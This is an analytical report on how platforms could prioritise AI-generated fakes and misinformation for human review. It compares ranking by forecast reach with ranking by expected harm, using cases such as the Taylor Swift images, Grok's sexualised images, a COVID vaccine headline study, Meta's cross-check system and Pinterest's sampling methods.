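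Unofficial accounts also reached some voters. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*, the New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated pro-Trump influencers, and some of their posts passed half a million views. Trump shared a video from one of the accounts.

AI ads did not sway voters, according to the early verdict reported by Javaid (2026) for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. The fakes therefore did not cost him the seat, but they may have cost him votes, because Democrats did well across the country and he might have won by more without the fakes. A better test would compare similar voters who did and did not see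 the ads. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, wrote after the vote that basic questions about AI's effectiveness remain open.

### Which incidents would a reach forecast have put first?

The incidents line up differently by reach and by documented harm:

| Incident | Known reach | Documented consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes in the 2026 Iran war | Hundreds of millions of views | Trump checked with generals, and people doubted real footage |
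| Top three fakes of June 2025 | Over 100 million views, perhaps not all for AI | None for these clips, though people dismissed real photos during the conflict |
| Taylor Swift images | Over 45 million views for one post | Sexual images of a real person, and a search block on X |
| Stolen Faces network | 22.1 million plays | Theft of creators' faces, with no measured effect on opinion |
| Carney deepfake | About 3.9 million views for two posts | None found |
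| Ukrainian lawmakers | About 130,000 views | None found |
| Biden robocall | Up to 20,000 calls | A 6 million dollar fine, with no measured effect on turnout |
| Pentagon image | Unclear | A market dip that lasted minutes |
| Grok images | 1.8 to 3 million images, views not counted | Sexual images of real people, including children, and investigations in several countries |

Reviewers using a perfect forecast of reach would have checked the war videos first and then the Swift post. Putting the war videos first is defensible because a false report of an attack can be dangerous, even if these did little provable damage. The Swift post also deserved its place, but more because of what the images showed than how many people saw them.

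The forecast would have failed on Grok. If each of the 3 million sexualised images had 100 views, together they would have had 300 million, about as many as the war fakes, yet every one would have been near the bottom of a queue sorted by reach. Including severity helps, but the order then depends heavily on how much weight it gets. With the example queue's numbers and a constant of 1,000 views, one Grok image of a real person would score 440,000, and a war clip with 30 million expected views would score about 30 million. Reviewers would open the clip first unless somebody raised the image's severity weight about 68-fold relative to the clip's.

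The Stolen Faces network would also have ranked low, unless the platforms scored its accounts together. The robocall, which led to the largest fine, would not have been in any platform's queue.

The comparison is biased because some harms leave better records than others. A woman who finds a fake of herself can report it, but a reader who slowly stops trusting the news may never notice the cause, so the war videos may have done more harm than the record shows. Incidents also get names only when a journalist, researcher or regulator notices them, which favours those with large audiences. The intimate fake in the example queue, with forty expected views, would probably never have made the table.

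## When does reach turn into harm?

The expected-harm formula multiplies future views by a fixed severity, so the millionth view counts as much as the first. Some harms do grow in proportion to views. Others occur only after a large number of people have seen the content, and some are nearly complete after a handful of views.

### Three shapes

Suppose a fake video claims that a vaccine causes heart attacks, and one viewer in 10,000 skips the vaccine because of it. Harm is then proportional to reach, so a million viewers lead to 100 missed vaccinations and two million lead to 200.

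The harm from a fake video of a supermarket's chief executive insulting customers might have a threshold. Suppose a boycott hurts the chain only if 20,000 people join it, and one viewer in 100 joins. Then the video does the company little harm until it reaches two million viewers.

Most of the harm from a fake intimate image comes early in its spread. Suppose the image does 300 units of harm by existing and 5 more for each of the first 40 people who see it. If those 40 are everyone the victim knows, later views by strangers add almost no harm. Fraud can do all its harm by reaching one person, as when a cloned voice of the boss persuades an employee to transfer half a million dollars.

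The table compares the first three fakes, counting each viewer once. The last column shows how much harm a platform prevents if it removes a fake after 1.5 million people have seen it, when it would otherwise have reached 3 million.

| Fake | Harm at 1,000 viewers | At 1.5 million | At 3 million | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine video | 0.1 missed vaccinations | 150 | 300 | Half |
| Boycott video | None | None | A damaging boycott | All |
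| Intimate image | 500 units | 500 | 500 | None |

If the boycott video had been heading for 5 million viewers, removing it halfway would have prevented nothing, because 25,000 people would already have joined. Even good forecasts of a post's spread are typically off by a factor of about two, which is enough to put a post on the wrong side of a threshold.

Usually, though, nobody knows where the threshold is, which makes the problem easier. Suppose an election's winning margin is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100,000 votes. A fake that shifts the margin by 1,000 votes has a 1% chance of changing the winner, and one that shifts it by 2,000 has a 2% chance. Expected harm is again proportional to the number of votes shifted, so the usual formula works. It stops working once polls show a large lead, when severity should fall, or a very close race, when it should rise.

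Thresholds also apply to the total content people see on a subject, not to a single post. The Stolen Faces network posted thousands of videos about Canada, so removing any one would have changed that total by only a few hundredths of a percent.

A forecast of reach hardly matters for front-loaded harms, and Meta's additive constant roughly accounts for this. With the numbers above, removing the intimate image after four viewers prevents 36% of the harm, and removing it after forty prevents none. But if the victim suffers for as long as the image stays online, harm also grows with time, so late removal still helps.

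### Exposure times persuasion

The best-known estimate of a proportional harm concerns COVID-19 vaccines. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published it in *Science* in 2024. They defined a story's impact as the number of people who saw it combined with how much it influenced them. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method:

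1. The team showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some from mainstream outlets and some known misinformation. Chance decided who saw what, so the team could measure how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated.
2. Other participants rated the headlines on traits such as plausibility and political leaning. One trait reliably predicted the effect, which was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health.
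3. Using crowd ratings and language software, the team predicted the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the US rollout.
4. They combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had viewed the link.

Vaccine links had 2.7 billion views in that period, of which 8.7 million, or 0.3%, went to links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. Flagged links lowered vaccination intentions more per view, but their total effect was only 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions by 2.28 points, 46 times as much, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

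A rough calculation shows how reach outweighed persuasiveness. In the experiments, false claims about the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 points. Facebook had about 233 million US users, so the flagged links got 0.037 views per user, and 0.037 × 1.5 gives a drop of about 0.056 points, close to the published figure. If the unflagged stories were as persuasive as the false claims, it would have taken about 350 million views to lower intentions by 2.28 points. If they were half as persuasive, it would have taken 700 million, about a quarter of all views of vaccine links.

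A Chicago Tribune headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably didn't read past the headline.

Fact-checkers look for false claims, and this story was true. People's intentions changed because the story suggested danger, which an accurate report of a rare event can do as well as a lie can. Large newspapers also have far bigger audiences than most sources of fabricated stories. Part of the gap may come from Facebook showing flagged posts to fewer people, in which case the 0.3% understates how useful flagging was.

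Allen estimates that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the sceptical stories, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). A drop of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million users would be 5.3 million people, so the estimate presumably allows for people who don't do what they say they will in surveys. The figure is still rough because the experiments measured intentions, and adding up effects over many views assumes that the fifth alarming headline affects a person as much as the first. If later headlines have less effect, the total is too high, especially for the unflagged stories, which people saw more often.

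*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on people's intentions. In one trial it describes, five false posts about COVID-19 vaccines slightly reduced the number of people in the UK and the US who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated. This is compatible with the Facebook result, because a small effect on each person can add up over hundreds of millions of views.

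The Facebook study supports including reach in a ranking, at least for harms that work through persuasion. It also shows a limit of any review queue, because the most damaging stories were never flagged. Even if they had been flagged, a moderator could have done little about an accurate report in a major newspaper. Moderators would face the same problem with an AI-generated picture attached to a true but unrepresentative story.

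### How fact-checkers judge urgency

Sehat, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 fact-checkers in 15 countries about how they choose which claims to check. Few described a systematic method. All of them prioritized claims that could lead to physical harm, and most also considered how widely a claim was spreading. One described a calculation much like expected harm, in which a small harm per person becomes large if many people act on a claim. Some leave a claim alone while few people have seen it because a fact-check would give it publicity, which a platform can avoid by quietly removing the post.

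The team combined the interviews with earlier classifications of online harm and with feedback from workshops. The result was the FABLE framework, a questionnaire with five dimensions:

| Dimension | A claim is more harmful if it | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Wears down trust in institutions or other people | Does it attack the election process? |
| Actionability | Pushes people towards direct action | Does it name a person, an address or a workplace? |
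| Believability | Convinces a particular community | Is reliable information that refutes it hard to find? |
| Likelihood of spread | Reaches more people in more places | Do the people spreading it have large followings? |
| Exploitativeness | Plays on fear or on a group's weaknesses | Does it target children or elderly people? |

Four experts then worked through a draft and suggested changes. All four said it matched their understanding of harm, though Sehat and colleagues acknowledge this was not a robust validation.

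FABLE doesn't produce a total score, and one of the experts warned against adding up the dimensions. Sehat and colleagues compare a post claiming that COVID-19 vaccines stop women getting pregnant with a politician's accusation that a rival committed sexual assault. Both may spread widely, and neither calls for action. The vaccine claim may be more believable, and the accusation may do more damage to trust in politics. Which to check first depends on how a fact-checker weighs women's health against a person's reputation and a fair election, a judgment that can't be made with a questionnaire. Meta faces the same choice when it sets its severity numbers, as would anyone using FABLE to order a queue.

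Some of the questions would have the same answer for most claims. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how language models handle misinformation, estimates that only 2.1% of claims that fact-checkers rated false ask the audience to do something. Those claims are worth a close look, but most harmful claims probably work by implication, like the headline about the doctor, which didn't tell anybody to avoid the vaccine.

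A single harm score is easier to sort by, but it can combine severity with reach. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation written by language models, rates harm from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means minor or local harm, 4 means significant harm across a population, and 5 means severe, large-scale or irreversible harm. The higher scores already include scale, so a platform that multiplied them by predicted views would count reach twice. To avoid this, it would need a separate score for the harm to each person who believes the claim.

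### From a false belief to an injury

In *Fact-checking what matters* (2026), Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a former journalist who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, sets out a model based on 250 past claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading. He looked for what separated the false claims that contributed to harm from similar ones that didn't. He counts only harm that others can verify, such as illness, violence or damage to a business, so a false belief or a moment of anger is not enough by itself. Earlier research must also show that similar claims have caused the same kind of harm.

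A fact-checker then answers three questions in order:

1. **Would someone who believed the claim have a substantially false picture of events?** A report of a plane crash that names the wrong type of plane doesn't qualify. A report that a healthy person has died does.
2. **Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question?** The number depends on the harm. Thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, about a child abuse ring in a Washington pizza restaurant, but it took only one of them to attack the place. A boycott of a large company or a changed election result needs thousands of people to act.
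3. **Can the people who believe it act on it, and do they want to?** They might act now, or only after hearing similar claims many times.

To judge whether people are likely to believe a claim, fact-checkers can look at comments and at what people do offline. Without such evidence, they consider the claim's plausibility, emotional pull, source and ease of understanding, and whether people have heard similar things before. An AI developer could do some of this before a file spreads, but much of the evidence appears only afterwards.

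Some falsehoods do harm even if nobody believes them. A false claim can damage the mental health of a vulnerable person it describes, and clickbait can spread a computer virus whether or not the reader trusts it. The intimate fake in the example queue is probably another example, since it can harm the person shown even if every viewer knows it's fake.

CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* describes a six-month test in 2024, in which Africa Check, the news agency AFP and the British charity Full Fact applied the model to 100 claims. They used seven questions when choosing what to check and 14 after they finished checking. Researchers from the University of Wisconsin-Madison found that the first seven questions helped fact-checkers drop claims with little potential for harm, but that different people struggled to apply the model consistently.

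### An axe mob that didn't exist

In February 2025 an AI-generated image appeared to show a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital. Elon Musk shared it, and it got more than 1.7 million views. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, give it as an example of a fake that could contribute to unrest or vigilante violence. The three questions help to explain why:

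1. No such incident took place, so anyone who believed the image had a substantially false picture of events.
2. Vigilante violence needs few believers, perhaps one. The image was easy to take in, frightening, and similar to other false stories about migrants, and a very prominent person had shared it.
3. Some believers could act, because hospitals and migrants' homes are within reach in a way that a distant war is not. The riots after the 2024 Southport murders had shown that some people were willing to.

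Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues rate the image's potential for harm, partly because repeated stories of this kind can make violence more likely. They don't attribute any actual attack to the image.

When a single attacker is enough to cause harm, a larger audience makes harm more likely, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose 1.7 million people saw the image, one in ten believed it, and one believer in a million would attack somebody because of it. The expected number of attackers is 0.17, and the chance of at least one is about 16%. That chance rises to 29% with twice the audience, 82% with ten times the audience, and almost 100% with a hundred times. The chance of at least one attacker is nearly proportional to reach at first and then levels off.

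The same study applied the model to 112 items that Full Fact checked between January 2025 and March 2026, all of them made, or possibly made, with the help of AI. It found that 46 could contribute to a specific harm and that 66 had little or no potential to do so. Of those 66 claims, 24 were believed by too few people, 19 were on topics of no consequence, and 17 were only narrowly inaccurate. For the remaining claims, the people who believed them couldn't act on them or had no reason to.

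High reach was a poor guide to harm. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no potential for harm. At most ten (45%) were therefore harmful, hardly more than the 41% for all items. One of the low-harm items was a fake picture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, in US custody. It was inaccurate only in a narrow sense, because US forces really had seized him. Another showed Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire, and the team judged that people who believed it had no way, or no reason, to do anything harmful. That may be less true of people in Dubai than of viewers in Britain.

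A fake video in which the Conservative MP George Freeman announced that he was joining a rival party, Reform UK, had only about 2,000 views, but it still came up in the news and at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament. Ranking content for review by forecast views would have put it near the bottom.

This sample can't show how common harmful AI content is, because Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking. It also contains no sexual fakes, which are one of the clearest examples of front-loaded harm. The model only predicts whether harm is possible. Two items can both have potential for harm while one has a hundred times the audience, so a platform could use the model to filter a queue and then sort the remaining items by expected harm.

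### Can software predict harm offline?

In *Leveraging Prompt-Based Large Language Models*, Ding, Carik and colleagues (2024) tried to link posts directly to public health. They collected 79,680 posts, dated May 2020 to October 2021, from 20 subreddits that Reddit had banned for opposing COVID-19 measures. They used GPT-4 to pick out statements of cause and effect, such as a complaint about feeling terrible since a vaccination, then sorted these into five topics and counted them by day.

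They then compared the counts with US health data, using a Granger causality test. One series "Granger-causes" another if adding its past values improves a forecast that already uses the other's own past. This doesn't establish a cause in the ordinary sense. For example, umbrella sales could Granger-cause rain if shoppers read the weather forecast.

| Topic of posts | What came first | Delay |
|---|---|---|
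| Masks | Posts, then COVID-19 cases | 5 days |
| Vaccines | Posts, then vaccinations | 4 days |
| Vaccines | Vaccinations, then posts | 14 days |
| Lockdowns | People in hospital, then posts | 9 days |
| Effects on society | Cases, then posts | 9 days |

Only the results for masks and vaccines could support a forecast of harm. Days with more sceptical arguments about vaccines tended to be followed by more vaccinations (a correlation of 0.41), the opposite of what a harmful effect would produce. More likely, vaccine requirements raised both. Mask arguments and cases could also share a cause, such as a new wave of infections that brought back mask rules.

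Chance may account for some of the findings. Five topics, five health measures and two directions gave 50 possible links, and about two or three would pass a 5% significance test by luck. The team reported eight. It also tried delays of up to 14 days, which made lucky results more likely.

News coverage claimed more than the study found. A Scientific American article, which the University of Maryland-hosted institute TRAILS republished as *AI Tool Predicts Whether Online Health Misinformation Will Cause Real-World Harm*, reports that hospitalisations and deaths spiked whenever such posts grew stronger. Ding and colleagues found that hospitalisations came before the posts about lockdowns, and they didn't test deaths. In the same article, Rebecca Weldon, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the study, suggests that online talk and offline behaviour reinforce each other.

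Local data may give a better signal than national totals, since a fake about a local hospital could affect one county's figures without visibly changing the national ones. The psychologists' consensus statement cites a study from early 2021 in which the amount of vaccine misinformation that Twitter users in a US county shared predicted changes in vaccine hesitancy there two to six days later. This doesn't prove that the misinformation caused the changes.

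Neither approach can identify which post to review first, since both relate the total volume of posts to the behaviour of a whole population. Allen, Watts and Rand's method does give a prediction for each item. They ran randomised experiments on some headlines and used the results to predict the effects of about a hundred times as many. A platform could similarly test a sample of synthetic videos, train a model on the results, and multiply the predicted effect of each new video by its forecast views.

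Testing content on willing participants would work only for harms that a survey can detect soon after they watch it. A researcher can ask participants whether they still plan to get vaccinated, but wouldn't get a useful answer by asking whether they would join a riot. Such tests also reveal little about fraud, where the harm may depend on reaching the one employee who can approve a payment.

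## What limits harm forecasting, and how could it be tested?

Cunliffe-Jones compares forecasting the harm from false claims to forecasting the weather, which improved greatly as meteorologists got better data and models. But a meteorologist knows by the next day whether it rained, while someone who predicts that a fake will lead to violence or illness often never finds out whether it did.

### Few outcomes to check against

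Cunliffe-Jones wrote in July 2026 that researchers still needed to compare the predictions of his three-question model for fact-checkers with real events. CAMRI's account of the 2024 trial sorts the possible consequences of the claims into eight fields, such as health and business, but doesn't report how often the predicted harms happened. Its closest evidence of an outcome is that authorities in France and the UK were investigating the consequences of two of the 100 claims.

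In 2026, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was also using the model to assess AI-generated misinformation, but no comparison with outcomes appears to be public yet.

The University of Wisconsin-Madison researchers who evaluated the trial recommended keeping a record of every claim the model assesses, including those it rates as harmless. Without a record of those, nobody could tell how many harmful claims the model misses.

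Such a record would grow slowly, because documented harm is rare. Suppose 2% of the claims with potential for harm lead to documented harm, compared with 0.5% of the others. Of Full Fact's 112 AI-related items, 46 had potential for harm and 66 had little or none, so we would expect about 0.9 documented harms in the first group and 0.3 in the second. Those numbers are too small to distinguish a good model from a useless one. With a hundred times as many claims, we would expect 92 and 33, and the difference would be obvious.

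Researchers could instead use outcomes that are more common and arrive sooner, such as answers in a survey experiment or complaints from people shown in fakes. Complaints alone are an unreliable guide, though. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of views going to rule-breaking posts on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

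### Verdicts exist only for reviewed posts

If software gives low scores to a new kind of fake, reviewers never see those posts. The records then contain no harmful examples of that kind, so a model trained on them learns that such posts are safe.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this problem in a system that looks for low-quality posts. Simple software handles the easy cases, and a model that processes both images and text selects which of the doubtful ones need a reviewer. The model raised the share of doubtful posts passed without review from about 20% to 42%, and the estimated share of bad posts that it missed fell slightly. Pinterest can estimate the share missed only because reviewers also check a random sample of the posts that the model passed.

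Suppose software flags 10,000 posts, and reviewers check the 1,000 with the highest scores and find 300 harmful ones. They also check a random 90 of the other 9,000 and find three. Each of the 90 represents 100 posts, so there are probably about 300 harmful posts among the 9,000, and the ranking missed about half of the harmful posts. Without the random sample, the platform would have no evidence that it had missed any. The estimate is rough because the sample contained only three harmful posts, and the true number among the 9,000 could plausibly be from 60 to 850.

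A purely random sample is inefficient when harmful posts are rare. In the daily sample that Dobi and colleagues describe, a post's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. The calculation corrects for this by weighting each post by one divided by its chance of selection, so a post with a 1 in 100 chance counts ten times as much as one with a 1 in 10 chance. If the risk scores become less accurate, the margin of error grows, but the estimate stays right on average.

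The Pinterest formula also adds a small constant to every risk score, so even a post with a score near zero has some chance of selection. Meta's bandit has no such minimum for posts that score zero.

Pinterest has a large language model label the sample, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. But small error rates matter a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of views go to rule-breaking posts, and the labeller catches 90% of those but wrongly marks 0.1% of everything else. The measured rate is then 0.19%, almost double the true one. If experts check part of the same sample, the platform can estimate both error rates and reverse the calculation:

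true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (share caught − false positive rate) = (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001

Human labels also change over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* shows nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples.

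Reviewing a random sample doesn't reveal how far a removed post would have spread. The model by Haimovich and colleagues can learn from the hours before a removal, but if reviewers reach the fastest-growing posts first, the posts with long histories will mostly be slow-growing ones, which distorts the data. Checking the sampled posts at random times avoids this distortion, because the time at which a post's history ends no longer depends on how it was spreading.

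### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose a platform forecasts 100,000 further views for a fake, and a reviewer removes it after 2,000 of them. The forecast will look fifty times too high. If the platform retrains its model on such view counts, the model will give the next fake of that kind a low forecast, and the fake will wait at the bottom of the review queue.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on forecasts that change what they predict. Hospitals have this problem too, as Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. If a model predicts that a patient with sepsis is about to develop dangerously low blood pressure, doctors can give fluids and steroids to prevent it. An audit would then find that the model overestimates the danger, and more so the better the treatment works. *When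 accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* similarly finds that a model may be doing some good even if it becomes worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones after a hospital starts using it.

Low forecasts can be self-fulfilling. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that refuses life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Those patients die more often without it, and the retrained model then predicts an even lower chance of survival for later patients. On a platform, a post with a low harm score gets no review, so nobody finds anything wrong with it and the score appears correct.

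Sometimes no single forecast can be right, because the platform's response to the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose a platform removes every post forecast to get more than 10,000 further views, and one post would get 50,000 further views if it stayed up and 500 if the platform removed it. If the forecast is 50,000, the platform removes the post and it gets 500. If the forecast is 500, the post stays up and gets 50,000.

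*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that the problem disappears if the forecaster gives a separate number for each action, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through that action. The forecasts of 50,000 views without removal and 500 with it are then both correct. A reviewer needs to know the difference between them, which is the number of views that removal would prevent.

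But the platform can check only one of the two forecasts for any post. If it always removes the posts with the highest forecasts, it never tests the "left up" forecasts that matter most. Boeken and colleagues also prove that the usual ways of rewarding forecasters for accuracy generally fail in this situation. For example, a team rewarded for accuracy could exaggerate its forecasts for unpredictable posts so that the platform removes them, because the views of a removed post are easy to predict.

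### New generators and campaigns of small posts

New image and video generators change what a risk score means. Detectors that caught most AI images from early 2023 missed many from late 2025, so the same score of 0.9 can correspond to very different chances that an image is fake, depending on when the score was given. A model therefore needs to be tested on posts newer than its training data.

Gao and colleagues do this by choosing a cut-off score on one month's posts and keeping it fixed for the next month. Retraining also helps, if the platform chooses the training examples well. In a test on six months of past data, with the model letting half of all posts through unreviewed, it missed 17.7% of bad posts when trained on random posts alone and 13.3% when trained on a mix of random, borderline and recent posts.

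Campaigns made of many small posts, such as the Canadian deepfake network that Steel describes, can evade a ranking even if every forecast is accurate. At the network's final pace of 108 videos a day, a reviewer who checks 20 videos an hour would need about 160 hours to check a month of its videos. If investigators could trace and ban the accounts in 40 hours, they would prevent the same views with a quarter of the work, and would also prevent later videos, at least until the operators opened new accounts.

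Ranking accounts can work better than ranking individual posts, even when nobody is coordinating the accounts. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, AI Forensics counted more than 43,000 videos, almost all made entirely with AI, from 354 accounts with over 4.5 billion total views. That is about 120 videos per account, so checking every account would take far fewer decisions than checking every video. Many of the videos may be harmless, so view counts can help reviewers decide which accounts to check first, but they don't measure harm.

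A platform could rank groups by linking posts that share footage, captions, posting times or typing errors and adding up their expected harm, including that of posts the group will probably make next. However, one mistake would then affect many people. Ordinary users also copy captions and reuse popular clips, so a shared format is a good reason to investigate a group but not to ban it.

### Who bears the mistakes

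Forecasts are likely to be worst in languages with few reviewers. Risk models have fewer verdicts to calibrate on in those languages, so their scores are less reliable and harmful posts are more likely to be misplaced in the queue. In the simulation of hate speech review on Twitter, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users gained almost nothing from ranking. Avadhanula and colleagues left the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets out of Meta's test results, so the 13% gain may not apply to those markets.

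A sample that is large enough for a whole platform can be far too small for one language. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that if 2% of posts break the rules, a sample of ten will usually give an estimate of 0% or 10%. Dobi and colleagues can break their daily sample down by country without collecting more data, but a sample of 10,000 posts drawn in proportion to views would include only about 20 from a country with 0.2% of the views. A platform that wants to know how its ranking performs in Pashto has to reserve some random reviews for Pashto posts.

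Ranking by reach also makes wrong removals more harmful, because the posts at the top of the queue are the ones most people would have seen. Since 2013, Meta has tried to limit this with cross-check, a system that gives some posts a further review before the company removes them. In October 2021, about 660,000 users and other entities were on lists that entitled them to this review, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. They included politicians, journalists, celebrities and valuable advertisers. For everyone else, a program selects which posts due for removal get further review, using factors such as predicted reach and the probability that the removal is a mistake. The reach forecast that brings a post to a reviewer can therefore also delay its removal.

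The most detailed account of how this worked is the *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022 by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Of the posts that the program picked out and reviewers checked again, about 80% turned out to break no rule in early 2022, and about 70% that spring. Those figures don't describe Meta's removals in general, because the program looks for likely mistakes. Meta didn't have enough staff to check every post the program picked out, and it removed any that nobody had checked within two to four days. Many of those posts were probably legitimate.

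The protection for listed users had the opposite flaw, because their posts stayed up while they awaited a decision. Decisions took more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One decision took 222 days. The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and they had 56 million views before Meta removed them. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

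The Board recommended hiding high-severity posts during further review. It also found that Meta had provided no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta has since changed the system, and its *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes plans to extend the protection to more users, partly by investing in a system that sends a post to several reviewers and takes a majority vote.

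Wrong removals are hard to detect unless the author appeals, so a platform needs random samples of both removed posts and posts that stayed up. Meta reported that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025, and that overall it had removed less than 0.1% of content incorrectly. But a platform-wide average can't show whether the mistakes were concentrated in a few languages.

### A workable test

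A platform could test its ranking with the queue it already has:

1. Before the month starts, freeze the forecasting model, the severity weights and the constant. When software flags a post, save the probability that it is harmful and the views it would get over various periods if it stayed up.
2. Have reviewers check a random sample of the flagged posts at random times, whatever their scores, with a minimum number for each language. Likely child abuse and intimate images should skip the test and go straight to a reviewer.
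3. Compare the saved forecasts with what happened, counting only the views from the time when each post was still up.
4. Divide the remaining flagged posts at random into groups, review each group in a different order with the same number of reviewer hours, and count the harmful views that each group gets.

The third step should concentrate on the top of the ranking, because forecasts that are right on average can still be too high there. Suppose 100 posts will each get 10,000 views, and the model forecasts 5,000 for half of them and 15,000 for the other half. The average forecast is right, but a reviewer who starts at the top first sees the half with forecasts that are 50% too high. The sample therefore needs extra posts with high scores, which are given less weight afterwards, as in Pinterest's sample.

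The fourth step avoids the main weakness of Meta's 2021 test, which measured success partly by Meta's own forecasts of future views. If the platform assigns posts to groups at random, the groups should get about the same number of harmful views when nobody reviews anything. Any large difference once review starts comes from the order of review, so the platform doesn't have to estimate how many views each removed post would have had. It still has to label a random sample of posts from each group, including posts no reviewer reached, to find out which views were harmful.

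All copies of a clip, and all accounts in a suspected network, should go into the same group. Otherwise, removing a fake in one group could also remove its copies in another. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest something similar for hospitals, randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals to use a model or not.

In a made-up example, each group has 10,000 flagged posts and 50 reviewer hours, enough to check 1,000 posts. Severity per view is 2 for misleading posts and 100 for posts that harass a private person. The table shows how many views harmful posts received after software flagged them.

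| Order of review | Views of misleading posts | Views of harassing posts | Severity-weighted views | Prevented per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 400,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | Baseline |
| Forecast views | 150,000 | 1,900 | 490,000 | 10,200 |
| Expected harm | 180,000 | 600 | 420,000 | 11,600 |

Both rankings are far better than order of arrival, and ranking by expected harm prevents about 14% more harm per hour than ranking by views. That lead depends on the severity weights. The two rankings would tie if harassment had a severity of about 46, and at a severity of 20 ranking by views would prevent more, with 10,040 per hour against 9,360. A platform should therefore report results for a range of weights.

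The test should also compare how many views legitimate posts get in each group. If those posts get noticeably fewer views under one ranking, that ranking is probably causing more wrong removals. When an item's existence is itself harmful, hours online would be a better measure than views.

A single viral fake could reverse the result. A misleading post that gets 200,000 views before a reviewer reaches it adds 400,000 to its group's total, nearly six times the 70,000 gap between the two rankings. If that gap typically varied by 300,000 between pairs of groups, the platform would need about 71 pairs to be confident that ranking by expected harm was better. That is around 700,000 flagged posts for each ranking, or 1.4 million in all, fewer than Meta's reviewers handled in a day in 2021. Spreading the test over several months would be better, because the posts from one day mostly reflect that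 day's news and the generators available then.
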